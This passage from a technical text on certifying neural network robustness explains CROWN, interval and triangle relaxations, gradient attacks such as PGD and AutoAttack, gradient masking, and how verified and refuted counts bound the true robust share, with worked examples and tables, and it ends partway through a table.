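Linear programs are slow to solve on a large network, partly because the triangles need a range for every neuron, and finding those ranges exactly takes more linear programs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which replaces the programs with direct calculation. CROWN keeps the triangle's upper line but uses only one lower line, y = αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.

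The calculation works backwards from the margin.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU whose weight is positive with its lower line and each ReLU whose weight is negative with its upper line. Both replacements can only lower the margin.
3. Substitute the previous layer's formula for each neuron's input, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
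4. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear function over the ball.

For an ℓ∞ ball, the last step subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If no neuron is unstable, the lines are the ReLU function itself and the coefficients are the gradient of the margin. The result is then μ(x) − ε‖g‖₁, the gradient estimate from the previous section, now proven to hold. CROWN likewise has no error in a purely linear network of any depth, because terms with opposite signs cancel in step 3, before the calculation takes any minimum.

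Before this can start, the verifier needs the values l and u for every hidden neuron, which it gets by running the same procedure on each layer in turn. Zhang and colleagues point out that the coefficients also depend on ε, because a wider ball gives wider ranges and therefore different lines. So the bound is not a straight line in ε, even though step 4 looks linear. The researchers report that the calculation takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

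CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. This rule is quick to compute but does not always give the best bound on the margin. In the running example with Γ = 0.2 and ε above 1, it gives the first neuron a slope of 1. The resulting bound on the margin is Γ + 1 − ε, so CROWN stops verifying at ε = 1.2. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, would verify up to about 1.22. A slope of one half gives the triangle's bound and verifies up to 1.4.

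The rule usually helps on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues found that on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's certified radius against a randomly chosen wrong class was on average 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

The rule can also make the bound jump as ε grows. Comparing u with |l| is equivalent to checking whether the centre c is positive, and in deeper layers c changes with ε. When c crosses zero, the slope of the lower line switches between 0 and 1. CROWN may then fail at one radius and succeed at a slightly larger one. This cannot happen with IBP, because a larger ball only widens its ranges.

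Tang proves that in some networks, tracing the bound all the way back to the input gives a far worse result than stopping at a middle layer and using that layer's interval ranges. The proof covers only a version of CROWN with equal slopes and ranges from IBP.

### How the errors add up

For relaxations with equal upper and lower slopes, Tang gives a limit on the total error. Each unstable neuron contributes its largest gap multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the final bound:

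e(ε) ≤ sum over unstable neurons of |coefficient| × largest gap.

The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. In the running example at ε = 0.5, ReLU(s) has a gap of 0.25 and a coefficient of −1, so the limit is 0.25, but the error is zero.

The limit grows with ε because the gaps widen for neurons that were already unstable and other neurons become unstable. Suppose 100 neurons in the first hidden layer have input centres spread evenly between −1 and 1, all with the same half-width δ.

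| Half-width δ | Unstable neurons | Sum of largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 5.3 |

Each time δ doubles, the number of unstable neurons doubles and the sum of the gaps quadruples. Once every neuron is unstable, the sum grows more slowly, and eventually it grows roughly in proportion to δ.

In the first hidden layer, δ is ε multiplied by the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. That sum depends on how many input values the neuron reads. If the squared weights add up to 1, a neuron that reads one value of a CIFAR-10 image has δ = ε, while a neuron that reads all 3,072 values with equal weight has δ of about 55ε. Tang averages the gap over random inputs and finds a lower limit on the error that rises with ε, the size of the weights and how evenly they are spread across the inputs. This result covers a single layer and the equal-slope relaxation.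 The full triangle would give an exact lower bound on one ReLU's output.

Errors accumulate across layers because the verifier computes each later layer's input ranges from the relaxed outputs of the layer before, which makes them wider than the true ranges. If the centre of an unstable neuron's input range stays fixed, every extra 0.1 of half-width adds between 0.05 and 0.1 to the neuron's gap. The wider range can also make a neuron count as unstable when its true input never changes sign. Both effects further widen the ranges passed to the next layer.

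On a fixed network with interval ranges, the number of unstable neurons never falls as ε grows, because each neuron's range contains its ranges at smaller radii. Published measurements are often less direct. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that the number of unstable neurons rose with the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 and on synthetic data. But they trained a separate network for each budget and summed the counts over training, so their result combines the effects of a larger ball and a different network. They suggest that larger budgets require a decision boundary with more linear pieces, which would also make more neurons unstable.

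### One falling curve, two causes

The table below compares the bounds for the two versions of the running example.

| ε | True margin, Γ = 0.2 | Intervals | Triangle | True margin, Γ = −0.3 | Intervals | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 |
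| 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.30 | −0.30 |
| 1.40 | 0.20 | −1.20 | 0 | −0.30 | −1.70 | −0.50 |
| 2.00 | 0.20 | −1.80 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −2.30 | −0.80 |

For each method, the bounds for the two versions differ by a constant 0.5. The triangle bound crosses zero in both versions, with Γ = −0.3 because the network has stopped being robust and with Γ = 0.2 because the relaxation has become too loose.

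A test set can contain both kinds of input. Take 100 inputs with this margin formula and with values of Γ evenly spaced from −0.495 to 0.495. All of them start with a positive margin. The numbers that are robust and verified are:

| ε | Robust | Verified by triangle | Verified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
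| 1.50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle's count falls from 100 to 50 between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, entirely because robustness is lost. The verifier's looseness causes all of the further fall from 50 to zero between ε = 1 and ε = 2. The count alone does not show where the cause changes.

Between 0.5 and 0.75, the interval count drops by 50 and the true count drops by 25, but none of the interval losses come from lost robustness. The 25 inputs that stop being robust have values of Γ below −0.25, and intervals had already failed on them at a smaller radius. The 50 inputs that intervals lose in this range have positive values of Γ and are robust at every radius. Comparing only the sizes of the two drops could wrongly suggest that half of the interval losses are due to lost robustness, so the comparison has to follow individual inputs.

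### What holds for every network

The error of all these methods vanishes as the ball shrinks to a point. With intervals, each half-width is at most ε times a constant that depends on the weights, so every range shrinks to the network's actual value. CROWN and the triangle relaxation are usually exact once the ball is small enough, because it then has no unstable neurons unless some neuron's input is exactly zero at the original image. So any input that the network classifies correctly with a positive margin can in principle be verified at some positive radius, though that radius may be too small to be useful.

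Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a given radius is coNP-complete. A relaxation that was exact on every ReLU network at every radius would decide this, so it cannot run in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

This does not determine how large the error is on a particular network, or where it begins. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) reports an adversarially trained model that kept 77.4% accuracy under attack, while methods based on the triangle relaxation certified only 20.9%. By contrast, Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks on the interval bounds, and the error rates from intervals and from a near-exact solver differed by at most 0.7 percentage points at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3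 and 0.4.

The error also depends on the signs of the weights. Tang shows that if all weights are non-negative and there are no added constants, linear bounds are exact from the second layer onwards, because no later neuron can receive a negative input. The effect of depth depends on the size of the weights. In Tang's example, every weight in a network d neurons wide equals 1/dᵖ. As depth increases, the error shrinks towards zero if p is greater than 1 and, once ε is large enough, grows without limit if p is less than 1. However, the network's scores shrink or grow by the same factor at each layer, so this result applies to the absolute error, not the error relative to the margin.

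The error can also shrink as the perturbation grows. One example is the margin ReLU(1 + 1.5s − 0.5s) − 0.5, in which separate neurons compute 1.5s and 0.5s. The true minimum inside the ReLU is 1 − ε, but intervals give 1 − 2ε. Intervals therefore stop verifying this input at ε = 0.25, although it stays robust up to the critical radius, ε = 0.5. The interval error grows to 0.5 at the critical radius, then shrinks because the interval bound has already reached its floor of −0.5 while the true margin is still falling towards it. The error returns to zero only at ε = 1, where the input is no longer robust.

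## How much do counterexamples and undecided cases reveal?

Relaxations bound the worst-case margin m(ε) from below. An attack searches the ball for an input with a low margin, and any margin it finds is an upper bound on m(ε), because m(ε) is the lowest margin in the ball. If the attack finds an input x′ with a negative margin, the network is not robust at this radius. Anyone can check this by running the network on x′ and measuring the distance from x to x′. The distance is worth recording because a counterexample at distance 0.03 disproves robustness at every radius from 0.03 upwards, even if the attack was allowed to search as far as 0.05.

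### How a gradient attack searches

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to train networks and to test them. PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the network gets closer to a wrong answer.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
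3. Move every input number by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any number that has left the ball back to the edge, then return to step 2.

Each round computes x_new = Π(x_old + η · sign(∇loss)), where Π pulls the result back into the ball. A single step of size ε from the original input gives the worst perturbation under the gradient estimate described earlier. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

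The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how the search can succeed or fail. With Γ = −0.3 and ε = 1, the network is not robust. Suppose an attack lowers the margin directly, starting from s = −0.2, where the margin is 0.5 and the slope is 1. With steps of 0.3, it moves to −0.5, where the margin is 0.2, and then to −0.8, where the margin is −0.1. This last point is a counterexample, so the critical radius is at most 0.8 (the true value is 0.7). But if the attack starts at a positive s, both neurons are on, the slope is zero and the attack never moves. A single random start therefore misses the counterexample half the time, but the chance that 20 independent starts all miss it is about one in a million.

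Extra effort also matters on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against PGD at radius 0.3 and then attacked it at the same radius.

| Attack | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
| 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Every attacked row uses the same network and radius, so the fall from 93.2% to 89.3% comes entirely from a longer search. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also describes such evaluations as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and implementation.

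Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to trust PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist where such attacks would not find them.

### Gradient masking

A network can have many counterexamples and still give an attack no useful gradient to follow, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Some of the defences had steps with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many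 computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Large scores alone can also cause masking by accident. PGD often uses the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose "cat" beats "dog" by 1.3, and someone multiplies every score by 100. The network still gives the same answer on every image, so no critical radius changes, but the gap is now 130, which makes the probability of "dog" less than 10⁻⁵⁶. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero.

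Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. Under an attack using cross-entropy, the network seemed to keep 79.67% accuracy at radius 0.031. A more varied set of attacks lowered this to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

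Attacks miss counterexamples in a masked network, so the attack curve (the share of inputs that the attack fails to refute) lies too high. The curve's shape can reveal this. At a radius of 255/255, the ball contains every possible image, so an input is robust only if the network gives the same answer to all of them. Yet *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an iterative attack that left one network with 16% accuracy at that radius. Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a warning sign, along with an attack whose success hardly rises as the radius grows and a gradient-free attack that outperforms a gradient-based one.

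Masking may also get worse as ε grows. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image to remove the perturbation. At 16/255, an attack with substitute gradients sometimes beat one with the network's true gradients, and the study suggests that unusual inputs make the true gradients less useful. If so, the attack curve, like the verified curve, becomes less accurate at large radii.

A network that shows none of the warning signs may still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list is not a conclusive test.

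### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make these failures less likely. It runs four attacks and counts an image as refuted if any of them succeeds.

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when progress stalls, and then continue from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other divides the margin by a gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
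- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which makes it well suited to finding an upper limit on the critical radius.
- Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

The researchers ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random components. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the other version. An MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 90.57% under each version of PGD but 88.56% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A stronger result from an attack without gradients is one of the warning signs above.

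AutoAttack remains common, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls it a standard for robustness evaluation. Croce and Hein, who introduced it, present it only as a minimum test for new defences.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states this limitation formally. For any attack that tries N points and declares the network safe if none is a counterexample, there are cases where the attack declares an unsafe network safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof makes the counterexamples rare. If they fill a fraction p of the region, N independent random points all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a billion, a million points all miss them 99.9% of the time. A failed attack would imply robustness only with an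 extra assumption, such as a known minimum size for any region of counterexamples or a search that provably covers the whole ball.

That proof covers only independent random points, and its example is a function that jumps from 0 to 1, which no ReLU network can compute. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, close both gaps for tests without randomness. They study edits that are supposed to remove a skill from a network, and they prove that no finite set of test queries can certify the removal, even if each query depends on earlier answers. Their construction combines three ReLU neurons into a narrow spike:

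β[ReLU(s − c + w) − 2ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(s − c − w)].

This is zero everywhere except between c − w and c + w, and it peaks at βw when s = c. Subtracting a tall enough spike from a network's margin, away from all the test points, creates a counterexample without changing the network's outputs at those points. The theorem covers tests that use only the network's outputs. But the spike also leaves the slopes at the test points unchanged, so PGD with fixed starting points would follow the same path as before and miss the counterexample too.

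In one of the researchers' examples, a grid of 40,401 points and a set of 300 random inputs both missed a band 0.0006 wide. The researchers also looked for such pockets in small, normally trained networks. They found none in networks with two or three inputs, but found three pockets in networks with four or five inputs, each filling less than 0.00015% of the input region. The SoundnessBench benchmark plants hidden counterexamples in networks to test verifiers.

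A failed attack on an input still gives an upper bound on how loose the verifier is there, although it does not show whether the input is robust. If the lowest margin the attack reached is 0.2 and the verifier's lower bound is −0.1, the worst-case margin lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so the over-approximation error is at most 0.3.

### The band between the two curves

Verification and attack together confine the true count at each radius:

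verified count ≤ true robust count ≤ number of inputs − refuted count.

The two ends differ by the number of unresolved inputs. Maleki and Adibi express the same interval as shares. Plotted against ε, the two ends form a band that contains the true curve.

Chiu and Zhang report lower and upper bounds on the number of robust images among 1,000 MNIST images at three radii, this time in the ℓ2 norm. The verified counts below come from α,β-CROWN with a 300-second limit.

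| Training | ℓ2 radius | Verified | Not refuted by PGD | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 797 | 916 | 119 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 424 | 732 | 308 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 124 | 485 | 361 |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 672 | 774 | 102 |
| Adversarial | 1.3 | 399 | 614 | 215 |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 248 | 471 | 223 |

On the ordinary network, the verified count fell by 673 between radius 0.3 and radius 0.7. At least 797 images were robust at 0.3 and at most 485 at 0.7, so at least 312 images lost their robustness, and the number could be as high as 792. On the adversarially trained network, the verified count fell by 424 between radius 1.0 and radius 1.5, while between 201 and 526 images lost their robustness.

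A wide band of unresolved images may be due to a weak attack as much as to a loose verifier. The 361 unresolved images at radius 0.7 could be robust images that α,β-CROWN could not verify, non-robust images whose counterexamples PGD missed, or a mixture. The band can also narrow without any improvement in the verifier. On the adversarially trained network, a verifier based on the triangle relaxation left 589 images unresolved at radius 1.3 but only 460 at 1.5. It had verified only 25 images at 1.3, so few more could become unresolved, while PGD found counterexamples for more images as the radius grew.

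### Following each input: an example with 200

Totals don't show which inputs changed verdict. Suppose a verifier and an attack run on the same 200 inputs at two radii. The rows below show the verdict at the smaller radius, and the columns show the verdict at the larger one.

| | Verified at larger | Refuted at larger | Unresolved at larger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified at smaller | 80 | 35 | 55 | 170 |
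| Refuted at smaller | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unresolved at smaller | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 70 | 200 |

The number of verified inputs falls by 90, from 170 to 80. Of those 90 inputs, 35 have a proof of robustness at the smaller radius and a counterexample at the larger one, so at least 39% of the lost verifications are real losses of robustness. The other 55 are undecided at the larger radius, and any number of them, from none to all, may be robust there.

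The true loss across all 200 inputs also depends on the 20 that were unresolved from the start. It is smallest, at 35, if the 55 are still robust and none of the 20 lost its robustness between the two radii. It is largest, at 35 + 55 + 20 = 110, if all 55 lost their robustness and all 20 were robust only at the smaller radius.

Without the pairing, the totals show only that between 170 and 190 inputs were robust at the smaller radius and between 80 and 150 at the larger, so the loss could be anything from 20 to 110. Following each input raises the minimum loss to 35 without extra computation. A loss of 20 would require exactly 170 robust inputs at the smaller radius and 150 at the larger. Those 150 would have to include the 15 inputs that were unresolved both times. Since any input that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller, the smaller radius would then have at least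 185 robust inputs, not 170.

The distances of the counterexamples may narrow the range further. If one of the five inputs in the bottom row has a counterexample inside the smaller ball, that input is not robust at either radius, and the maximum loss drops by one.

### A free test for verifier failure

A proof of robustness at one radius also covers every smaller radius. If an input is verified at a larger radius but not at a smaller one, the verifier has therefore failed to prove robustness that holds at the smaller radius. Researchers can check for such failures by comparing the verdicts a study already has.

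CROWN can fail this test when the slope of a lower line switches between 0 and 1, and so can DeepPoly, which *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes as equivalent. Consider the margin

ReLU(1 − ReLU(s − 0.1)) + 0.5,

with s starting at 0. It never falls below 0.5, so the network is robust at every radius. CROWN gives these results for the outer neuron:

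| Radius ε | Input range of outer neuron | Slope of lower line | Bound on the margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.4 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Verified |
| 1.8 | −0.7 to 1 | 1 | −0.2 | Unresolved |
| 2.5 | −1.4 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Verified |

At 2.5 the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part, so the slope switches to 0 and the bound recovers. A slope of 0 would have worked at 1.8 as well. A later method, α-CROWN, lets each slope take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts them all by gradient descent to improve the final bound, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes. That should make reversals rarer, but the descent may stop before it reaches the best slopes.

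Verifiers with a time limit can also produce reversals. A search may happen to split the problem well at the larger radius and badly at the smaller one, or the computer may be busier during the run at the smaller radius.

With plain intervals, an input that fails verification at one radius cannot pass at a larger one, because the lower bound on the margin never rises as the ball grows. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) uses this property to find the exact radius at which intervals stop verifying an image. A standard root-finding routine finds this radius, where the bound crosses zero, usually in two to four iterations. In the example above, intervals happen to be exact and verify the input at every radius.

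The test can show that a verifier is loose, but not that it is tight. Intervals pass it on every network, however loose they are. In the 200-input example, all 80 inputs verified at the larger radius were also verified at the smaller one, so the test gives no evidence of looseness, and the 55 undecided inputs stay undecided.

Attacks can produce the opposite reversal, finding a counterexample at one radius and none at a larger one. Before plotting either curve, a researcher should count each proof as valid at all smaller radii and each counterexample as valid at all larger ones.

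### Critical radii known only to within an interval

Each input's critical radius lies between its largest verified radius and its smallest refuted radius. Bosman and colleagues call the distance between these two the verification gap. If there is no proof, the interval starts at zero, and if there is no counterexample, it has no upper end. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. For example, when a patient tests negative at one visit and positive at the next, the infection began at some unknown time in between.

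A timeout should not be treated as an upper bound on the critical radius. Uddin and colleagues search for this radius by repeatedly halving an interval, and their program counts a timeout as a failed attempt. They point out that after a timeout, the interval's lower end is still valid but its upper end is not. None of their queries timed out.

The Turnbull estimator, published by Bruce Turnbull in 1976, is a standard way to turn such intervals into a single curve. It finds the distribution that makes the observed intervals most likely, without assuming a shape such as the log-normal. With two radii, it estimates only three shares: inputs whose critical radius is at most the smaller radius, between the two, or above the larger. It starts from a guess and divides each input among the ranges its interval allows, in proportion to the current shares. It then adds up these portions to get new shares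 and repeats the process until the shares stop changing noticeably.

For the 200 inputs, the estimated shares settle at 5.8% robust at neither radius, 31.0% robust only at the smaller, and 63.2% robust at both. That gives 188 robust inputs at the smaller radius and 126 at the larger, a loss of 62. By this estimate, about 18 of the 55 inputs that went from verified to unresolved lost robustness and 37 remained robust. The split was similar among verified inputs that got a definite verdict at the larger radius, with 35 refuted and 80 still verified.

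The estimator usually relies on the assumption that the reason a verdict is missing is unrelated to where the true value lies in its interval. That is plausible when a clinic fixes its appointments in advance, but doubtful here because failed queries cluster around the critical radius, as they did for Bosman and colleagues. The 115 inputs with definite verdicts may therefore be a poor guide to the 55 without them.

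Whether the estimate of 62 is too high or too low depends on the attack and the verifier. If the attack is strong and the verifier is loose, most undecided inputs are robust, so 62 would be too high. If the attack is weak and the verifier is tight, most undecided inputs have counterexamples that the attack missed, so 62 would be too low. The estimator returns 62 in both cases because the intervals are the same.

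Dropping the undecided inputs relies on a similar assumption and uses less of the data. Only 125 of the 200 inputs have a definite verdict at both radii, and 35 of those, or 28%, lost their robustness. Among all 200, the true share is between 17.5% and 55%, whatever the reason for the missing verdicts.

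## What does a tighter verifier on the same network show?

A tighter verifier might settle some of the 55 undecided inputs in the 200-input example. The experiment keeps the network's weights, the inputs, the norm and the radii fixed, and changes only the verifier.

The worst-case margin does not depend on the verifier, so it cancels out of the comparison. If verifiers A and B give the lower bounds L_A and L_B for the same input and radius, then

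L_B(ε) − L_A(ε) = e_A(ε) − e_B(ε).

Errors are never negative, so A's error is at least L_B − L_A. If A's bound is −0.3 and B's is 0.2, the input is robust and A's error is at least 0.5. If B is sound, every input that B verifies and A does not is robust, and A failed to verify it because its bound was too loose or it ran out of time.

Finding no gain from a tighter verifier proves much less than finding one, because both verifiers may be too loose. In the earlier set of 100 inputs that share the two-neuron margin formula, neither intervals nor the triangle relaxation verifies any input at ε = 2, although 50 are robust.

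### The best relaxation of one neuron at a time

In 2019, most fast verifiers relaxed each neuron separately, and some fell short of the full triangle relaxation because they used a single lower line or wider input ranges than necessary. Salman and colleagues calculated the best result that any method of this kind could reach:

1. For each hidden neuron, layer by layer, solve two linear programs for the lowest and highest input that the earlier triangles allow.
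2. For each wrong class, solve one more linear program for the smallest gap between its score and the correct class's score.

They also proved that a common alternative that uses the Lagrangian dual of the original problem cannot give a better bound. They named this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. Measuring it took about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time.

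The table shows results for one ordinarily trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as shares of the test set. The fast method uses the triangle but sets its parameters by a simple rule. The exact solver solves a mixed-integer program with a time limit of one hour.

| ℓ∞ radius | Verified, fast method | Verified, optimal relaxation | Verified, exact solver | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
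| 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 46.6% |

At radius 0.02, the optimal relaxation verified 8.7 percentage points more of the images than the fast method, and the exact solver verified another 12.9 points. So at least 12.9% of the images were robust but could not be verified by any method that relaxes neurons one at a time. At radius 0.03, this share was at least 17.0%.

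At 0.05, the exact solver's lead shrank to 3.9 points, but the relaxation had not necessarily become tighter. The exact solver left 40.7% of the images unresolved, so robust images that the relaxation missed could make up anywhere from 3.9% to 44.6% of all the images. Comparing two verifiers is a good way to measure looseness only when the better one decides most cases.

As the perturbation grew from 0.02 to 0.03, the optimal relaxation's verified share fell by 39.3 points. The true robust share fell by between 7.0 and 38.5 points, so it is unclear from these figures whether lost robustness caused most of the decline in the verified share.

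Salman and colleagues also estimated critical radii for ten MNIST images. On a small, ordinarily trained convolutional network, the fast method verified an average radius of 0.0150 and the optimal relaxation of its kind verified 0.0189, while PGD found counterexamples at an average of 0.0527. The optimal relaxation therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between the fast method and PGD. Some of the remaining gap may be due to PGD missing smaller counterexamples.

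The barrier matters less on some networks. The exact solver finished on a network trained on relaxation bounds at radius 0.1 and found that 14.5% of the images were misclassified or not robust, compared with the optimal relaxation's upper bound of 17.2%.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation is loose partly because it treats the error of each neuron separately, even though neurons in the same layer depend on the same input. In the two-neuron network with Γ = 0.2, for example, the triangle's false counterexample has ReLU(s + 1) = 0 and ReLU(s) = 0.2. The real network cannot produce this combination, because ReLU(s + 1) ≥ ReLU(s) for every s. A multi-neuron relaxation can include that inequality as a constraint. The bound for ε above 1 then becomes Γ, which is exact, and the input is verified at every radius.

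*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable can be represented by a one-layer ReLU network that multi-neuron relaxations analyse exactly. Networks with more inputs are harder to analyse exactly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the barrier extends to multi-neuron relaxations, so these are not exact on every ReLU network.

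Cutting planes are another way past the single-neuron limit. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive these constraints from branch and bound. Suppose the verifier proves that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both off. With z = 1 for a neuron that is on and z = 0 for one that is off, every counterexample must satisfy

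z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse the same kind of information, in the form of conflicts, between radii. Here the verifier adds it to the relaxation, where it can tighten the bounds in other branches. The verifier then tries to prove the same case with fewer neurons fixed, because a constraint on fewer neurons rules out more cases.

Zhou and colleagues compared several verifiers on an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3. PRIMA, a multi-neuron verifier, verified 44.5% of the images. β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bounds, verified 71.0%. The basic version of the new method verified 76.5%, exactly the share that the attack had failed to refute. The true robust share must therefore be 76.5%, and PRIMA missed robust images amounting to 32.0% of the test set. (The method's default configuration verified slightly fewer images, 75.5%.)

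The gap did not close on a larger CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255. PRIMA verified 38.0% of the images, β-CROWN 47.5% and the new method's default configuration 54.5%, while the attack found no counterexample for 65.0%. At least 16.5% of the images were therefore robust but not verified by PRIMA, and another 10.5% remained undecided.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation keeps track of how pairs of neurons vary together. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to build one:

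1. Write each ReLU with input z and output y as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last equation forces y to be either 0 or z.
2. Write each range l ≤ x ≤ u as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.
3. Put the number 1, the network's inputs and all neuron outputs into one vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which holds the product of every pair. Every constraint is now linear in the entries of P.
4. Drop the requirement that P comes from a single vector, and require only that it is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀPu is never negative for any vector u.

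After step 4, P can be an average over several vectors, so the constraints only need to hold on average. This makes the problem convex but also allows combinations that the network cannot produce.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) illustrates the benefit of the extra information with the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where the point (x₁, x₂) lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the origin. The true minimum is −√2, about −1.41, because x₁ and x₂ cannot both equal 1. The triangle relaxation treats each input as ranging from −1 to 1 and replaces each ReLU with the line (x + 1)/2, which gives a minimum of −1.71. The semidefinite method uses lines with the same slopes but a smaller constant term, and gives the exact minimum. With n neurons, it can reduce that constant by a factor of up to √n.

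Under the ℓ∞ norm, x₁ and x₂ can both equal 1, so the true minimum is −2 and the triangle relaxation is exact. Gains measured under ℓ2 may therefore not carry over fully to ℓ∞.

Salman and colleagues point out that semidefinite relaxations are sometimes looser than the triangle and sometimes tighter. In the two-neuron network, the two methods happen to give the same bound at every radius. If s has mean a and the mean of s² is at most ε², the averaged constraints allow the mean of ReLU(s) to be as large as (a + ε)/2, which is the triangle's upper line. With Γ = 0.2, both methods stop verifying the input at ε = 1.4, although it stays robust.

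*(DNN)^2* (2026) uses doubly non-negative relaxations, which add to the standard semidefinite relaxation the requirement that no entry of the matrix is negative. The resulting bounds were consistently tighter than the standard ones, and often exact.

### How much looseness a semidefinite verifier revealed

Semidefinite relaxations take a lot of computation because the matrix P has a row for every input value and every neuron. Chiu and Zhang note that even an MNIST network with 200 neurons needs a matrix of nearly a million entries. Their method restricts P to a low rank r, which reduces the number of variables from about n²/2 to about nr, where n counts the inputs and neurons. They found that a rank of no more than 10 was enough.

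The restricted problem is no longer convex, so a solver might stop at a value that is too high to be a valid lower bound. Chiu and Zhang avoid this by computing the final bound from the problem's Lagrange multipliers. That bound is valid even if the solver has not found the best solution.

They tested the same networks as Salman and colleagues under the ℓ2 norm; the previous section gave α,β-CROWN's results on these networks. For the ordinarily trained network, the table compares the optimal single-neuron relaxation with the tightest version of the semidefinite method on 1,000 correctly classified images.

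| ℓ2 radius | Verified, single-neuron | Verified, semidefinite | Not refuted by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
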